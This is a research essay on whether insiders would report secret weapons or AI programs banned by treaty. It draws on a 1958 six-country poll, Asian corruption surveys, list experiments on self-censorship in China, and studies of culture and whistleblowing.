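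*Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, concludes that human sources will matter more because of AI. It predicts that AI will make technical intelligence cheap but fill the world with disinformation and noise, and may make electronic communication less secure. Human sources may also be easier to catch, because the article expects counterintelligence services to use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate.

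### False reports as a countermeasure

A government that cannot silence every insider could instead discredit the reporting channel by flooding it with false reports, as both Portnoy and Rotblat warned. Suppose the authority receives 1,000 reports, of which five are genuine, and its screening keeps all five and rejects 95 per cent of the rest. It must then investigate about 50 false reports along with the five genuine ones. If the cheating state sends another 9,000 false reports, the authority must investigate about 500 to find the same five. A state with good AI systems could easily write thousands of plausible technical reports.

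A government that wanted to see inside a foreign laboratory could also plant a false report as an excuse for an inspection, because Portnoy's scheme passes reports to the rival power. Some informants would lie without any government prompting them, as defectors have done for their own benefit. Portnoy feared that a stream of ambiguous reports would cause repeated international crises and soon destroy the treaty.

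Rotblat compared the problem of false reports to hoax calls about bombs on aircraft, which societies had learned to manage. He proposed ignoring anonymous reports, investigating informants before acting on what they said, and perhaps punishing deliberate lies. These precautions would deter honest informants most in a closed society. An engineer there would have to give her name to an office that her government might have infiltrated, and trust officials not to treat an honest mistake as a lie. The routine visits that Baker and colleagues propose would be a better defence, because each false report would require someone who could pass as an engineer. However, a closed state could train some of its real engineers to lie.

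### What the disagreement turns on

The most important unknown is what share of insiders in a closed society would speak, since the difference between one in 850 and one in 2,000 could determine whether cheating is worthwhile. Protection and asylum might raise that share if fear keeps insiders silent, but they would achieve less if people were reluctant to expose their own group under any government. Another important unknown is whether insiders would speak while the work was still going on.

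The sceptics also assume that open societies expose their own violations. Whether they do depends on how often their insiders have reported violations and what happened to those who did.

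## What people say they would do: the 1958 treaty poll and the Global Corruption Barometer

Pollsters cannot question the staff of a secret program, so estimates of how many insiders would report wrongdoing usually start from surveys of the general public. In 1958 William Evan, a sociologist at Columbia University, asked people whether they would report a violation of a disarmament treaty, but he could ask only in democracies. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, has since surveyed people in China and many other countries, but it asks about bribes and dishonest officials.

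### Six democracies in March 1958

Evan ran his poll for Melman, who wanted to know whether the public would support inspection by the people. George Gallup's American Institute of Public Opinion and its partners interviewed people in person in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany and India between 7 and 13 March. The newspaper *Yomiuri* interviewed people in Japan from 13 to 29 March.

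The interviewers asked three main questions. Would people favour a worldwide organisation that made regular inspections to ensure that no nation, "including Russia and the United States", was making atom bombs, hydrogen bombs or missiles? If such an organisation existed, would they favour making it "each person's duty to report" any secret attempt to make these weapons? And if they knew that someone in their country was "attempting to secretly make forbidden weapons", would they report it to the organisation's office there?

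| Country | People interviewed | Favour inspection | Favour a duty to report | Would report | Yes to all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 200 | 91% | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| United States | 1,610 | 70% | 73% | 80% | 56% |
| West Germany | 282 | 92% | 86% | 73% | 71% |
| France | 287 | 85% | 74% | 63% | 57% |
| India | 250 | 78% | 71% | 63% | 60% |
| Britain | 1,000 | 72% | 54% | 50% | 44% |

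Evan had expected support to fall from one question to the next. A respondent can approve of inspection without having to do anything, but someone who promises to report may have to give evidence against a friend, a neighbour or their own government. Support did fall in Britain, France, West Germany and India, but in the United States it rose at each step. Americans who opposed inspection often said that the Russians could not be trusted. Those who would report a violation talked about the law, saying, for example, "Law should be obeyed", so an American could dislike the treaty and still promise to report anyone who broke it.

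Respect for the law would encourage people to report only under a treaty like Melman's, which made reporting a duty. Where reporting remained a crime, that respect would give the same people a reason to keep quiet.

### What respondents understood by "someone"

Portnoy thought the third question was poorly designed because it asked about "someone" in the country without mentioning the government. He could not tell how many respondents had considered that this person might be acting for the state. Some may have imagined a criminal gang or a group of extremists. Reporting a gang to an office that one's own government had agreed to host would help the government, much like making a sanctioned complaint. Other respondents probably did think of governments, since the first question had named two nations as possible violators, but the answers do not separate the two groups.

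Evan's own check on the questions gives some support to this objection. He also put them to members of two organisations in New York whose views he expected to differ sharply: 32 members of the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigned for international control of atomic weapons, and 76 members of the American Legion, a veterans' organisation that stressed patriotism and military strength. Among the scientists, 84 per cent said they would report a violation. So did 59 per cent of the Legion members, a higher share than among the British public, although only 53 per cent of the Legion members wanted any inspection at all. Evan suggested that people faced with an unfamiliar question may have relied on familiar ideas, such as peace or doing one's legal duty. If so, many of those who said yes had not decided to put mankind before their country.

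### Who answered, and what they feared

Japan's first place is uncertain. With a random sample of 200 people, the Japanese figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and the American figure about two, so Japan's three-point lead could be due to chance. The Japanese sample was also unusual, since 43 per cent were college graduates and it had too few manual workers, rural people and people over fifty. The shortage of manual workers may have lowered the result, because 92 per cent of the manual workers in the sample said they would report, compared with 81 per cent of other workers. The poll does show that willingness was well above Britain's in Japan, which would surprise someone who expected a group-minded culture to discourage reporting.

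More than half of the Japanese manual workers were fishermen, who Evan thought might be especially aware of radioactive fallout. Four years earlier, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific had irradiated the crew of a Japanese tuna boat. The fishermen's answers may reflect their views on nuclear weapons more than their general willingness to report wrongdoing.

In all six countries, people who worried more about a nuclear war were more willing to report a violation, which suggests that fear of war was a motive. Countries where more people were "very worried" also tended to have more people who said yes to all three questions. The rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order, but six countries are too few to support a strong conclusion. Fear could motivate people to report violations of an AI agreement in the same way only if they feared AI as these respondents feared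 the hydrogen bomb.

The Indian figure is probably too high. Interviewers chose people from electoral registers that listed relatively few women, so only 61 of the 250 respondents were women. Of these, 44 per cent said they would report a violation, compared with 69 per cent of the men. If women had made up half the sample, the overall figure would have been about 57 per cent instead of 63. The interviewers also covered only two states and Delhi, which together had about a quarter of India's population. Rotblat, who relied on the poll when he revived the idea of citizens' reporting, was wrong about India on both counts when he wrote that the samples matched each population by sex and age and that men and women answered alike.

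Evan and Melman both drew attention to the scientists and engineers, who would be most likely to recognise a violation. Across the six countries, 84 per cent of them said they would report it, compared with 69 per cent of everyone else. But the poll included only 51 of them, so the margin of error is about ten points, and Evan did not say how many came from each country. If most were American, nationality would explain much of the difference, because 80 per cent of all Americans said they would report a violation.

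### From the poll to a secret program

Evan was careful about predicting behavior because the idea of reporting to an international inspectorate was new to most people, and he assumed their opinions about it were fairly weak. He was more hopeful because respondents seemed to value peace and because public support for a law tends to grow after it passes. But he made an exception for "government efforts to undermine the agreement". That is a large exception, since a government with a secret weapons program would be making such efforts.

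Still, Melman's argument could hold even if the poll was badly wrong. In the earlier example of a secret project with 287 insiders, the chance of exposure was 76% if one person in 200 was willing to speak. Even in Britain, which had the lowest figure in the poll, one in 200 would speak if only one in a hundred of those who said yes kept their word. That would be a hundredfold gap between what people said and what they did, compared with a gap of about sevenfold among the Amsterdam students.

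The calculation assumes that insiders resemble the public, but governments vet people for secret work. A national poll cannot measure how much this vetting lowers the share who would report wrongdoing.

The sociologist Johan Galtung surveyed Norwegians in 1964. Portnoy reports that an overwhelming percentage favoured inspection by the people and were willing to take part, but gives no exact figures. Galtung later included the study in *Essays in Peace Research*, where its title describes the respondents as a Norwegian population sample. Norway had no nuclear weapons, so its citizens could promise to report violations without expecting to have to report their own government. The survey adds another open society to the six that Evan polled.

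Neither survey covered a closed society. Evan regretted leaving the Soviet Union and its allies out of the 1958 poll, but he could not reach people there. Melman doubted that their answers would have meant much, because opinion polling depends on people being able to criticise their government without serious reprisal. In 1993 Rotblat suggested repeating the poll and including the countries of the former Soviet Union and those that wanted to build nuclear weapons.

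### The Global Corruption Barometer

Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer reaches several closed societies, because many of their governments officially condemn bribery and tolerate questions about it. *Global Corruption Barometer Asia 2020* (Vrushi, 2020) reports answers from nearly 20,000 adults in 17 countries and territories. In most of these places, the pandemic prevented the planned home visits, so interviewers telephoned randomly generated numbers between June and September 2020 and used quotas to balance the sample. In Vietnam and Sri Lanka, interviewers had already questioned people face to face in 2019. Most national samples had about 1,000 people, while those in China and India had 2,000. Analysts weighted the answers to match each population, and the margins of error range from 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points.

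None of the published questions covers whether respondents themselves would report corruption. In the closest one, respondents chose whether ordinary people in the country can "report incidents of corruption without fear" or "risk retaliation or other negative consequences if they speak out". Across the region, 54 per cent said that people risk retaliation and 42 per cent said that they can report without fear.

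The question was about ordinary people, but Vrushi presents the 54 per cent as people who think they themselves will suffer retaliation if they report corruption. A respondent with a powerful relative might consider himself safe but others at risk. "Negative consequences" also covers everything from an unpleasant conversation to prison. The figure measures how dangerous people believe reporting is, which is only one of the things that affect whether they would do it.

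The table gives the results for five places, all from interviews in June and July 2020. Only people who had used a public service in the previous year answered the question on bribes, and only those who knew something about their country's anti-corruption agency rated it.

| | China | India | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear reprisals for reporting | not published | 63% | not published | 69% | not published |
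| Ordinary people can make a difference against corruption | 58% | 56% | 47% | 48% | 39% |
| Government fights corruption well | 84% | 63% | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| Anti-corruption agency does well | 83% | 73% | 48% | 60% | 64% |
| Paid a bribe for a public service | 28% | 39% | 2% | 10% | 17% |

In this survey, fear of reprisals does not consistently rise as political freedom falls. South Korea had the highest published level of fear in the region, although it has a free press and competitive elections. In Myanmar, 67 per cent said that people could report corruption without fear, but those interviews took place about six months before the army seized power in February 2021, so they don't describe the country under the military government that followed. Vrushi counts both Myanmar and Bangladesh among the region's authoritarian states, but in Bangladesh 63 per cent feared reprisals.

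### The missing figures for China

The notes to the Asian edition list questions that interviewers did not ask in Vietnam or Sri Lanka. In Vietnam, they did not ask about reprisals or whether the authorities would act on a report. The notes list no omitted questions for China, which implies that people there answered the question about reprisals, but the published results give no Chinese figure.

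Vrushi names Myanmar, the Philippines and Malaysia as the only countries where a majority thought people could report without fear. So if interviewers asked the question in China, Japan or Taiwan, at most half of the respondents there thought so.

The regional figure of 54 per cent is a rough average that counts every country equally, so the Maldives has as much influence on it as China. People in sixteen countries answered the question, and Vrushi gives enough information about six of those countries to estimate that the other ten averaged about 55 per cent or more. China is one of those ten, but its own figure could be well above or below that.

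The published Chinese answers are hard to interpret. About 28 per cent of people who had used a public service in China had paid a bribe, compared with 2 per cent in Japan. Yet 84 per cent of Chinese respondents thought their government was fighting corruption well, compared with only 24 per cent of Japanese respondents. Chinese respondents may have been judging the direction of change, since 64 per cent believed corruption had fallen over the previous year. Vrushi also suggests that people under authoritarian rule may be reluctant to blame the government. They have good reason to be cautious in a telephone interview, since they cannot know who else is listening.

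### Europe and the former Soviet states

Transparency International's 2021 edition for the European Union found that about 45 per cent of people feared reprisals for reporting corruption. That is nine points below the Asian average, but the published figures within Asia vary by much more than nine points. The 2016 edition for Europe and Central Asia covered 42 countries, including many former Soviet states. When asked why more people did not report corruption, 30 per cent of respondents gave fear of the consequences as the main reason. Two in five of those who had reported it said they had suffered retaliation.

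The 30 per cent does not show that Europeans and Central Asians were less afraid than Asians, because the two surveys asked different questions. In 2016 people chose one main reason from several, so someone who was afraid but also thought reporting was useless could choose uselessness as the main reason. The 2020 question offered only a choice between safety and fear. The retaliation figure is useful in a different way because it records what happened to people who reported, but it omits those who stayed silent out of fear, and they may have faced greater dangers.

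### Trust, fear and the belief that reports matter

People might be more willing to report wrongdoing if they trust the authorities to protect them and to act. Grant Walton and Caryn Peiffer tested part of this idea in Papua New Guinea (*The impacts of education and institutional trust on citizens' willingness to report corruption*, 2017). Better-educated people were more willing to report corruption, and education made more difference among those who believed the government would deal with it.

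The Asian results are a less direct test. The survey asked how likely it was that "appropriate action would be taken" against a government official whom the respondent reported, and 59 per cent expected action. Since 54 per cent feared reprisals, at least 13 per cent must have both expected action and feared reprisals. An official might lose his job, for example, and still have friends who could punish the person who reported him.

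Comparing countries does not settle how confidence in the authorities relates to fear of reprisals either. In Myanmar, 94 per cent of those who knew the anti-corruption agency thought it did well, and most people believed that reporting was safe. In Bangladesh, 86 per cent approved of the agency, but most people feared reprisals. Fear was more common in South Korea than in Bangladesh, and approval of the agency was much lower. Confidence in the authorities might reduce an individual's fear in all three countries without explaining why the countries differ.

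A multilevel analysis could separate the two by estimating how trust affects fear or willingness among people in the same country, then testing whether characteristics of the country, such as its courts or press, explain what remains. Vrushi reports statistical models of how men and women differ in paying bribes and using personal connections, but none that predicts fear of reprisals. Even a good model could not predict willingness from these answers, because the survey did not ask about it. It also could not correct for people who said they trusted the government because they were afraid to say otherwise.

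### From bribes to state secrets

The Barometer's bribery questions cover six services: police, courts, clinics and hospitals, schools, identity documents, and utilities such as water and electricity. Someone who reports a policeman for demanding money is usually his victim and knows exactly what happened, and such complaints are officially allowed. An engineer on a secret weapons or AI project may not have been harmed, and she would be exposing something her own leaders had ordered.

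Myanmar in 2020 shows how different reporting corruption can be from reporting a secret weapons program. Most people there thought that reporting corruption was safe, and the anti-corruption commission had investigated senior officials. But Vrushi notes that the commission had no authority over the military, which would have run any such program. The commission therefore could not have helped a soldier with something to report about the army.

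The surveys are more informative where people are afraid to report wrongdoing. Someone who is afraid to report a clerk for taking a bribe is unlikely to feel safer exposing a program that the national leadership wants to hide. But being willing to report the clerk is little evidence that someone would expose the program.

Respondents who say that people risk reprisals may have different reprisals in mind. A South Korean may be thinking of a lost promotion or hostile colleagues, while a respondent in a closed society may be thinking of the police. An agreement that guaranteed people their jobs might reassure the South Korean, but the other respondent would need protection from the state.

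## Whether survey answers can be trusted under authoritarian rule

Someone who is afraid to report wrongdoing may also be afraid to tell an interviewer so. Survey researchers use the term sensitivity bias for the error that arises when respondents hide answers they think are dangerous or shameful. Under authoritarian rule, this bias usually makes the government look more popular than it is. Its effect on questions about reporting wrongdoing is harder to predict, because the safe answer depends on what people would report and to whom.

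### Which answer is the safe one

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* that sensitivity bias occurs only when four conditions hold. Respondents must have in mind a person or organisation that might object to their answer, believe it could learn or guess the answer, think they know which answer it wants, and expect someone to suffer if they give a different one. People in a police state may well meet all four conditions when a stranger comes to their door with a questionnaire.

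People living under authoritarian rule may give pollsters the answer that seems safe, whether or not it is true. If asked whether they trust the government, the safe answer is yes. It is probably also yes if they are asked whether they would report a corrupt county official to the Communist Party's telephone line, since the Party says it wants such reports, and some may agree without intending to call. Others may worry more about the official's friends than about the Party, so they may say no and call anyway. The safe answer to whether they would tell foreign inspectors about a secret weapons program is no, so a poll would miss some of the people who would do it. A treaty that made such reporting a duty would make the safe answer less clear, because respondents would have to guess whether their government meant it.

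Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out. If 20 per cent of respondents falsely say they would report wrongdoing and another 20 per cent falsely say they would not, the totals would be correct even though 40 per cent of answers were false. Checking only the totals would not reveal the errors.

### Who people think is asking

Afrobarometer, which surveys most African countries, ends its interviews by asking who the respondent thinks sent the interviewer. Its interviewers say they work for an independent organisation, but *The Autocratic Trust Bias* (Tannenberg 2017) reports that in the 2011–13 round, 56 per cent of respondents thought the government had sent the interviewer and only 29 per cent thought the interviewer was independent. In Guinea, 56 per cent of those who suspected the government said they trusted the president "a lot", compared with 31 per cent of those who did not.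 In Ghana, which was far more democratic, the gap was only four points.

Tannenberg's *The autocratic bias* (2022) extends the comparison to more than 228,000 people in 37 countries. Suspecting that the government had sponsored the survey changed people's answers about trust, approval and corruption in the more autocratic countries but not in the more democratic ones, and it had no systematic effect on answers to harmless questions. In the earlier paper, people with this suspicion were less likely to say that most people in the president's office were corrupt, but their answers about tax officials differed little from other people's. People may therefore answer corruption surveys fairly honestly about minor officials but much less honestly about the leaders who would order a covert program.

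People who suspect that the government is behind a survey may differ from others in ways unrelated to fear. Tannenberg controls for age, sex, education, rural residence and interest in politics. The two groups also expressed similar trust in their neighbours, so those who suspected the government were not simply more trusting in general. The groups' gap in political trust changed with political events. In Kenya it appeared after the election violence of 2007–08, and in Madagascar it was large after an unconstitutional change of power and disappeared after democracy partly recovered. These changes took only a few years, which suggests that the regime mattered more than any lasting national habit of deference. Sudan was an exception, because people there who suspected the government expressed less trust in the president.

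People can be afraid to admit fear in a survey. Tannenberg cites a study of Ethiopia in which people who believed the state had ordered the survey were less likely to say that they feared speaking about politics. The same could happen with the Global Corruption Barometer's question about whether people can report corruption without fear. Some of the most frightened respondents may have said that they could, so the survey may understate fear where it is greatest.

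### Hiding one answer among several

A list experiment lets people express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless items, for example, and reports how many apply but not which ones. The other sees the same four plus a sensitive item, such as trusting the government. Because the groups are random, they should count the same number of harmless items on average, so any difference between their averages comes from the sensitive item.

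Suppose the first group averages 2.10 items and the second 2.75. The difference is 0.65, so about 65 per cent of people trust the government. If 90 per cent say they do when asked directly, direct questioning overstates trust by about 25 percentage points. The method reveals the answer of anyone who counts every item or none, so researchers choose items so that few people would accept or reject all of them.

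*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) surveyed 1,602 people in China online between April and June 2018, soon after the country removed the limit on how many terms its president may serve. One group counted how many of these they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. A second group's list also included the central government, and a third group's list included the local government instead. The survey used a separate list to ask about the change to term limits.

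### What the experiments in China found

Dai (2014) found self-censorship with a list experiment in Beijing. The political scientist Wenfang Tang found much less of it in face-to-face interviews with a national sample in 2012–13. In June and November 2020, a market research company surveyed about 2,000 people online each time, using quotas to match the census by age, sex, income and province.

| Question and survey | Yes, asked directly | Yes, by list | Gap in points |
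|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the central government (Tang, 2012–13) | 92% | 88% | 4 |
| Trust the central government (Nicholson and Huang, 2018) | 90.4% | 76.7% | 13.7 |
| Trust the local government (Nicholson and Huang, 2018) | 72.3% | 67% | 5.3 |
| Support removing the term limit (Nicholson and Huang, 2018) | 59.6% | 37% | 22.6 |
| Support Xi Jinping's leadership (2020 surveys) | about 94% | 65–70% | 24–29 |

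In *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, Robinson and Tannenberg (2018) ran four online list experiments and found gaps of 16 to 22 points. Nicholson and Huang cite a 25-point gap from the version published a year later and a 28-point gap from another online study.

When the 2020 surveys directly asked people who said they would not protest against the government for their reason, only 8 per cent gave fear of the consequences. In the list experiment, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were too afraid to protest. Concealment may not explain the whole difference, because the direct question made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, and someone could feel both.

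Researchers disagree about why Tang found so little concealment. Nicholson and Huang suggest that face-to-face interviews may have produced different results from online ones, and that the subject may have become more sensitive by 2018. Tang's lists also hid individual answers less well. They included things that others could check, such as going to a sports match every week, and interviewers in such surveys have seen respondents count items on their fingers. The online samples tended to be younger and better educated than the population. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger people, so estimates from online samples could be too high for the country as a whole. The 2020 surveys used broader quotas and still found a large gap, although they too reached only people who were online.

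Jason Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, argues that high trust may be genuine and that list experiments, being more complicated, may introduce larger errors than they remove. Careless answers could cause such errors. Someone who picks a number at random averages 2 on a list of four items and 2.5 on a list of five, so guessing pulls every result towards 50 per cent. If 90 per cent of people really trusted the government and a fifth of respondents guessed, the list experiment would show 82 per cent, and the eight-point difference would look like concealment. But guessing would explain the whole gap over Xi Jinping only if about 60 per cent of respondents had guessed.

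Hickel also cites *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, which tested unconscious attitudes by timing how quickly people associate the government with good or bad words. The test found unconscious trust in the government in China, but this was unrelated to the trust that the same people stated. That is poor support for taking stated answers at face value, and a quick positive response might itself be a habit learned from fear.

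Politeness may also distort survey answers. Nicholson and Huang found that people who adjust their behavior to impress others overstated their trust in the central government more than other people did. If some respondents praise their leaders out of politeness, removing the penalties for criticism would not make every respondent candid.

### How precise the lists are

The averages from other countries fall within the Chinese range. Blair and colleagues combined 21 experiments in which they expected people to overstate support for authoritarian rulers. The average overstatement was 14.2 points, according to the paper's *Errata*, and they estimate that about half of such overstatements lie between 4.5 and 23.9 points. They found almost no concealment of racial or religious prejudice, so the method does not automatically produce large gaps. Tannenberg cites list experiments in Russia that put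 Vladimir Putin's approval rating nearly ten points below what people said openly.

Any single list experiment gives an imprecise result, because only half the respondents see the sensitive item and the harmless items add noise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, a direct question typically has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a list experiment. A list experiment would need about 28,000 respondents to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Many researchers have used samples so small that a direct question, despite its bias, would probably have given a more accurate estimate.

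Nicholson and Huang conclude that people fear the central government more than the local one, but this conclusion is uncertain. They estimate local trust at 67 per cent, with a margin of error that extends below 50 per cent, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. Their result for the term limit is also uncertain, although it does not indicate the majority support that people expressed openly.

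### Refusals

Some researchers look for signs of fear in how many people answer "don't know". Chinese respondents have avoided questions about their government unusually often in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll, but people in most of the authoritarian countries it covers have not. Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, shows that a low refusal rate is weak evidence of honesty, because critics who would say "don't know" out of mild fear may praise the government when they are more afraid.

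He models the answer as a compromise:

x* = (d × r + c × t) / (d + c)

In the formula, t is the person's true opinion and r is the answer the regime wants, both on a scale from 1 (very critical) to 5 (very supportive), with "don't know" at 3. The penalty for displeasing the regime is d, and the discomfort of lying is c. Suppose a critic has t = 1 and c = 0.5, and the regime wants a 5. If d is 0.1, the formula gives 1.7, which rounds to 2, or mild criticism. If d is 0.5, it gives 3, so she says she doesn't know. If d is 0.9, it gives 3.6, which rounds to 4, or mild support.

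Shamaileh simulated 1,000 democracies and 1,000 autocracies whose citizens all held the same range of opinions. The average refusal scores were almost equal, at 0.025 and 0.029, although people in the harsher autocracies hid their opinions far more. The result depends on his assumption that the regime dislikes silence. Refusals would be a better guide to how much people hide where a government punishes only open criticism.

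### What governments let researchers ask

The harshest governments allow no independent polling, so cross-national averages leave out the countries where fear is probably worst. Other governments remove particular questions or make researchers wary of asking them. Afrobarometer, for example, did not ask people in Swaziland, an absolute monarchy, whether they trusted their leader.

Polling can be dangerous for the pollster too. The policy journal American Affairs describes the case of Yang Guansan, who ran surveys in China in the 1980s. After the government crushed the protests of 1989, investigators found his report on the desk of Zhao Ziyang, the ousted Party leader. The authorities blamed Yang for instigating riots and imprisoned him until 1991. He then resumed his surveys, and in 1992 he used many questions from a leading American survey.

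Since 2004, Chinese rules have barred foreign organisations from surveying people in China directly. They must hire a licensed Chinese firm, and officials must approve any social survey in advance. The rules also prohibit surveys that endanger national security or reveal state secrets. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau fined the Mintz Group, an American company that investigates businesses for clients, about $1.5 million for unapproved survey work. A licensed firm would risk its business by asking engineers whether they would expose a secret government program.

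### An experiment on reporting

Researchers do not appear to have published a list experiment on whether people under authoritarian rule would report an official or leak a secret. The nearest work on China concerns reports that the state welcomes. PoliSciData's *How Citizen Reporting Makes Censorship Popular in China* summarises a survey in which over half of respondents said they had reported online content. Some may have exaggerated to seem loyal, and even those who did report content may not be willing to expose the government.

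In a useful experiment, researchers would describe an engineer who discovers a computing project that an international agreement forbids. They would randomly vary whether a manager had acted alone or national leaders had ordered the project, and whether the report would go to a ministry or to foreign inspectors. In each of the four cases, some respondents would say directly whether they would report the project. Others would see a list of actions and say only how many they would take, and half of these lists would include reporting the project. Running the same experiment in China and the United States would show whether willingness to report differed, and whether respondents in one country overstated it while those in the other understated it.

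Under Blair and colleagues' assumptions, each case would need roughly 3,000 people to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point gap, or about 12,000 in each country. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive item on only one, would roughly halve that number. Researchers could instead use an endorsement experiment, which EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* recommends for politically sensitive subjects. They would ask everyone about a harmless proposal and tell half of them that a known whistleblower supports it. Any difference in approval between the two groups would indicate what people think of the whistleblower, but not whether they would report wrongdoing themselves.

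Neither method would correct people's overconfidence. A list experiment hides a respondent's answer from the police, but she may still sincerely believe she would be braver than she is, as most of the Amsterdam students did. A list experiment also could not measure the small shares that matter most for a covert program. One willing insider in 200 and one in 2,000 differ by less than half a percentage point, and an ordinary list experiment would need more than half a million respondents to tell them apart.

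## Culture as an explanation: collectivism, power distance and the choice of channel

People may honestly tell a survey that they are unwilling to report wrongdoing, and their upbringing may explain this better than fear of punishment by the state. If so, an agreement that removed the penalties for reporting would change little in a collectivist country. South Koreans debated this after a 2001 anti-corruption law gave legal support to employees who disclosed misconduct. Park, Rehg and Lee (2005) report in *The Influence of Confucian Ethics and Collectivism on Whistleblowing Intentions* that critics said such laws suited individualist Western societies and would damage the harmony of Korean organisations.

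### Why culture might keep people silent

The critics had in mind social consequences that a law cannot remove. In a collectivist workplace, colleagues expect loyalty from one another, and exposing one of them harms the whole group. Park and colleagues write that South Koreans tend to see whistleblowing as outright betrayal. Where power distance is high, a junior employee who accuses a manager also breaks the rules about how to treat superiors. This may matter more in organisations that resemble families, where staff are expected to obey managers much as children obey their parents.

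Concern for face, meaning a person's standing in the eyes of others, also discourages formal reporting. A formal report humiliates the wrongdoer and perhaps the manager who promoted him, so an employee who wants the wrongdoing to stop may prefer to speak to him privately. Personal ties can also discourage reporting. The Chinese word *guanxi* refers to networks of people who owe one another favours, and someone who reports a member of her network may lose the help of all the others. Court-ordered reinstatement does not restore her colleagues' trust.

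If the cultural explanation is right, people in collectivist countries should be less willing to report wrongdoing than people in individualist ones. Within any one country, the most collectivist people should be the least willing. High power distance should make people especially reluctant to accuse their superiors.

Confucian texts, which critics of the Korean law invoked, can support either side. In 1995 Chua and Gould discussed the case of a Hong Kong government pharmacist who had disclosed misconduct, and argued that Confucian ethics favoured whistleblowing. They cited a saying that it is cowardly to do nothing when righteousness calls for action. Vinten replied with a passage saying that people who respect their parents and elder siblings rarely challenge the authorities. Confucian loyalty also required a subject to tell his ruler frankly when the ruler was wrong. Because this duty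 was to speak to the ruler himself, the tradition supports internal reports more clearly than reports to a newspaper or a foreign government.

### Comparisons of Chinese and Western respondents

Most direct comparisons with China support the cultural explanation. Keenan (2007) studied Chinese and American managers in *Comparing Chinese and American Managers on Whistleblowing*. The Americans were more likely to report wrongdoing, according to *Snitches get Stitches and End up in Ditches*, a review of 217 studies by Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues. Keenan was interested in differences in both culture and social structure, and a comparison of two countries is not enough to determine which of these factors is responsible for the gap.

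Clark, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparative Study of the Whistleblowing Activities*, gave their own questionnaire to 1,541 working adults in China, Taiwan, Russia and the United States. Americans were the most willing to report wrongdoing. Guanxi influenced Chinese and Taiwanese respondents more than Americans or Russians, which is consistent with the argument about personal ties. But Americans also feared retaliation least. Chinese respondents may have been less willing to report because they expected worse treatment from employers and officials, which would be sensible in any culture.

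*Whistle-blowing & peer reporting* (2003), a study from the University of Lethbridge in Canada, found that Canadians felt more responsibility for reporting than Chinese participants did. The Chinese participants were also less likely to blow the whistle than to report a peer. Reporting a peer is easier than reporting a superior or the organisation itself, so either deference or group loyalty could explain this result.

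Cheng, Karim and Lin (2015), in *A cross-cultural comparison of whistleblowing perceptions*, surveyed British and Chinese students at the University of Glasgow. The Chinese students were less likely to report wrongdoing and less accepting of people who did. This is some of the better evidence for a cultural explanation, because both groups were living under Scottish law. However, Chinese students who planned to return home may have imagined a Chinese employer, and people who can afford to study abroad are not typical of their country.

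Nicholls and colleagues also list studies in which Americans were more willing to report wrongdoing than Singaporeans, Jamaicans and Croatians. Americans and Indians did not differ, although Hofstede scored India far lower on individualism (48) and far higher on power distance (77). All four comparisons involve Americans, who may be unusually willing to report for some other reason, such as a long history of laws that pay informants. If so, most such comparisons would appear to support the cultural explanation even if collectivism had no effect.

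### How group loyalty can favour reporting

Trongmateerut and Sweeney (2013) predicted and found the opposite result when they compared Americans with people in Thailand, to which Hofstede gave an individualism score of only 20. In *The Influence of Subjective Norms on Whistle-Blowing*, the Thai participants had more favourable attitudes to whistleblowing and stronger intentions to report. They also scored higher on subjective norms, the belief that the people who matter to you think you should do something.

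Collectivism can encourage reporting when the wrongdoing harms the group. A manager who falsifies the accounts may enrich himself, but if the company collapses, everyone else loses their job. An employee who puts the group first then has a good reason to expose him, because staying silent would protect one colleague and harm all the others. She has a reason to keep quiet only if she thinks reporting him would harm the group more than the wrongdoing does.

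Subjective norms also had a greater influence on the Thai participants' intentions than on the Americans'. A simple model shows why this could raise or lower willingness:

W = a + sN

A person's willingness to report can be written as W = a + sN, where a is the part that comes from her own opinions, N is how strongly her group approves of reporting (from −1 to 1), and s is how much she cares about its approval. Suppose a is 0.2 for everyone, while s is 0.3 for an individualist and 0.6 for a collectivist. If the group mildly approves (N = 0.5), the collectivist is more willing to report, at 0.50 compared with 0.35. If the group mildly disapproves (N = −0.5), she is less willing, at −0.10 compared with 0.05. The numbers are invented, but they show how collectivists could be more willing than individualists to report a fraud that threatens their company and less willing to report a scheme that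 benefits it.

Group opinion appears to matter most for external reports. Park and Blenkinsopp (2009), in *Whistleblowing as planned behavior*, surveyed 296 South Korean police officers. Officers were more willing to report internally if they had a favourable attitude to reporting, thought that people important to them would approve, and felt able to do it. For external reports, only this expected approval made a significant difference.

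### South Korean officials

Comparing people within one country avoids some of these problems, because they all live under the same national laws. In August 2003, Park and colleagues asked 343 local government officials in South Korea what they would do if they found wrongdoing at work. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), the officials averaged 3.01 on statements about reporting it internally, 2.42 on statements about reporting it externally, and 3.67 on statements that they would suffer for reporting.

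The researchers distinguished two kinds of collectivism. Horizontal collectivists value cooperation and shared goals but see other group members as equals and do not submit easily to authority. Vertical collectivists put duty to the group first and accept its hierarchy. For each extra point officials scored on horizontal collectivism, their willingness to report was about 0.3 points higher, both internally and externally. Vertical collectivism had no significant effect, so the second prediction of the cultural explanation failed, at least in this sample.

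Confucian values had mixed effects. Officials who put more emphasis on honouring parents and ancestors were less willing to report, which fits the comparison between offices and families. But those who most valued loyalty and obedience to the nation and the organisation were more willing to report internally, perhaps because they see reporting to their superiors as part of their duty. They were not significantly more willing to report externally.

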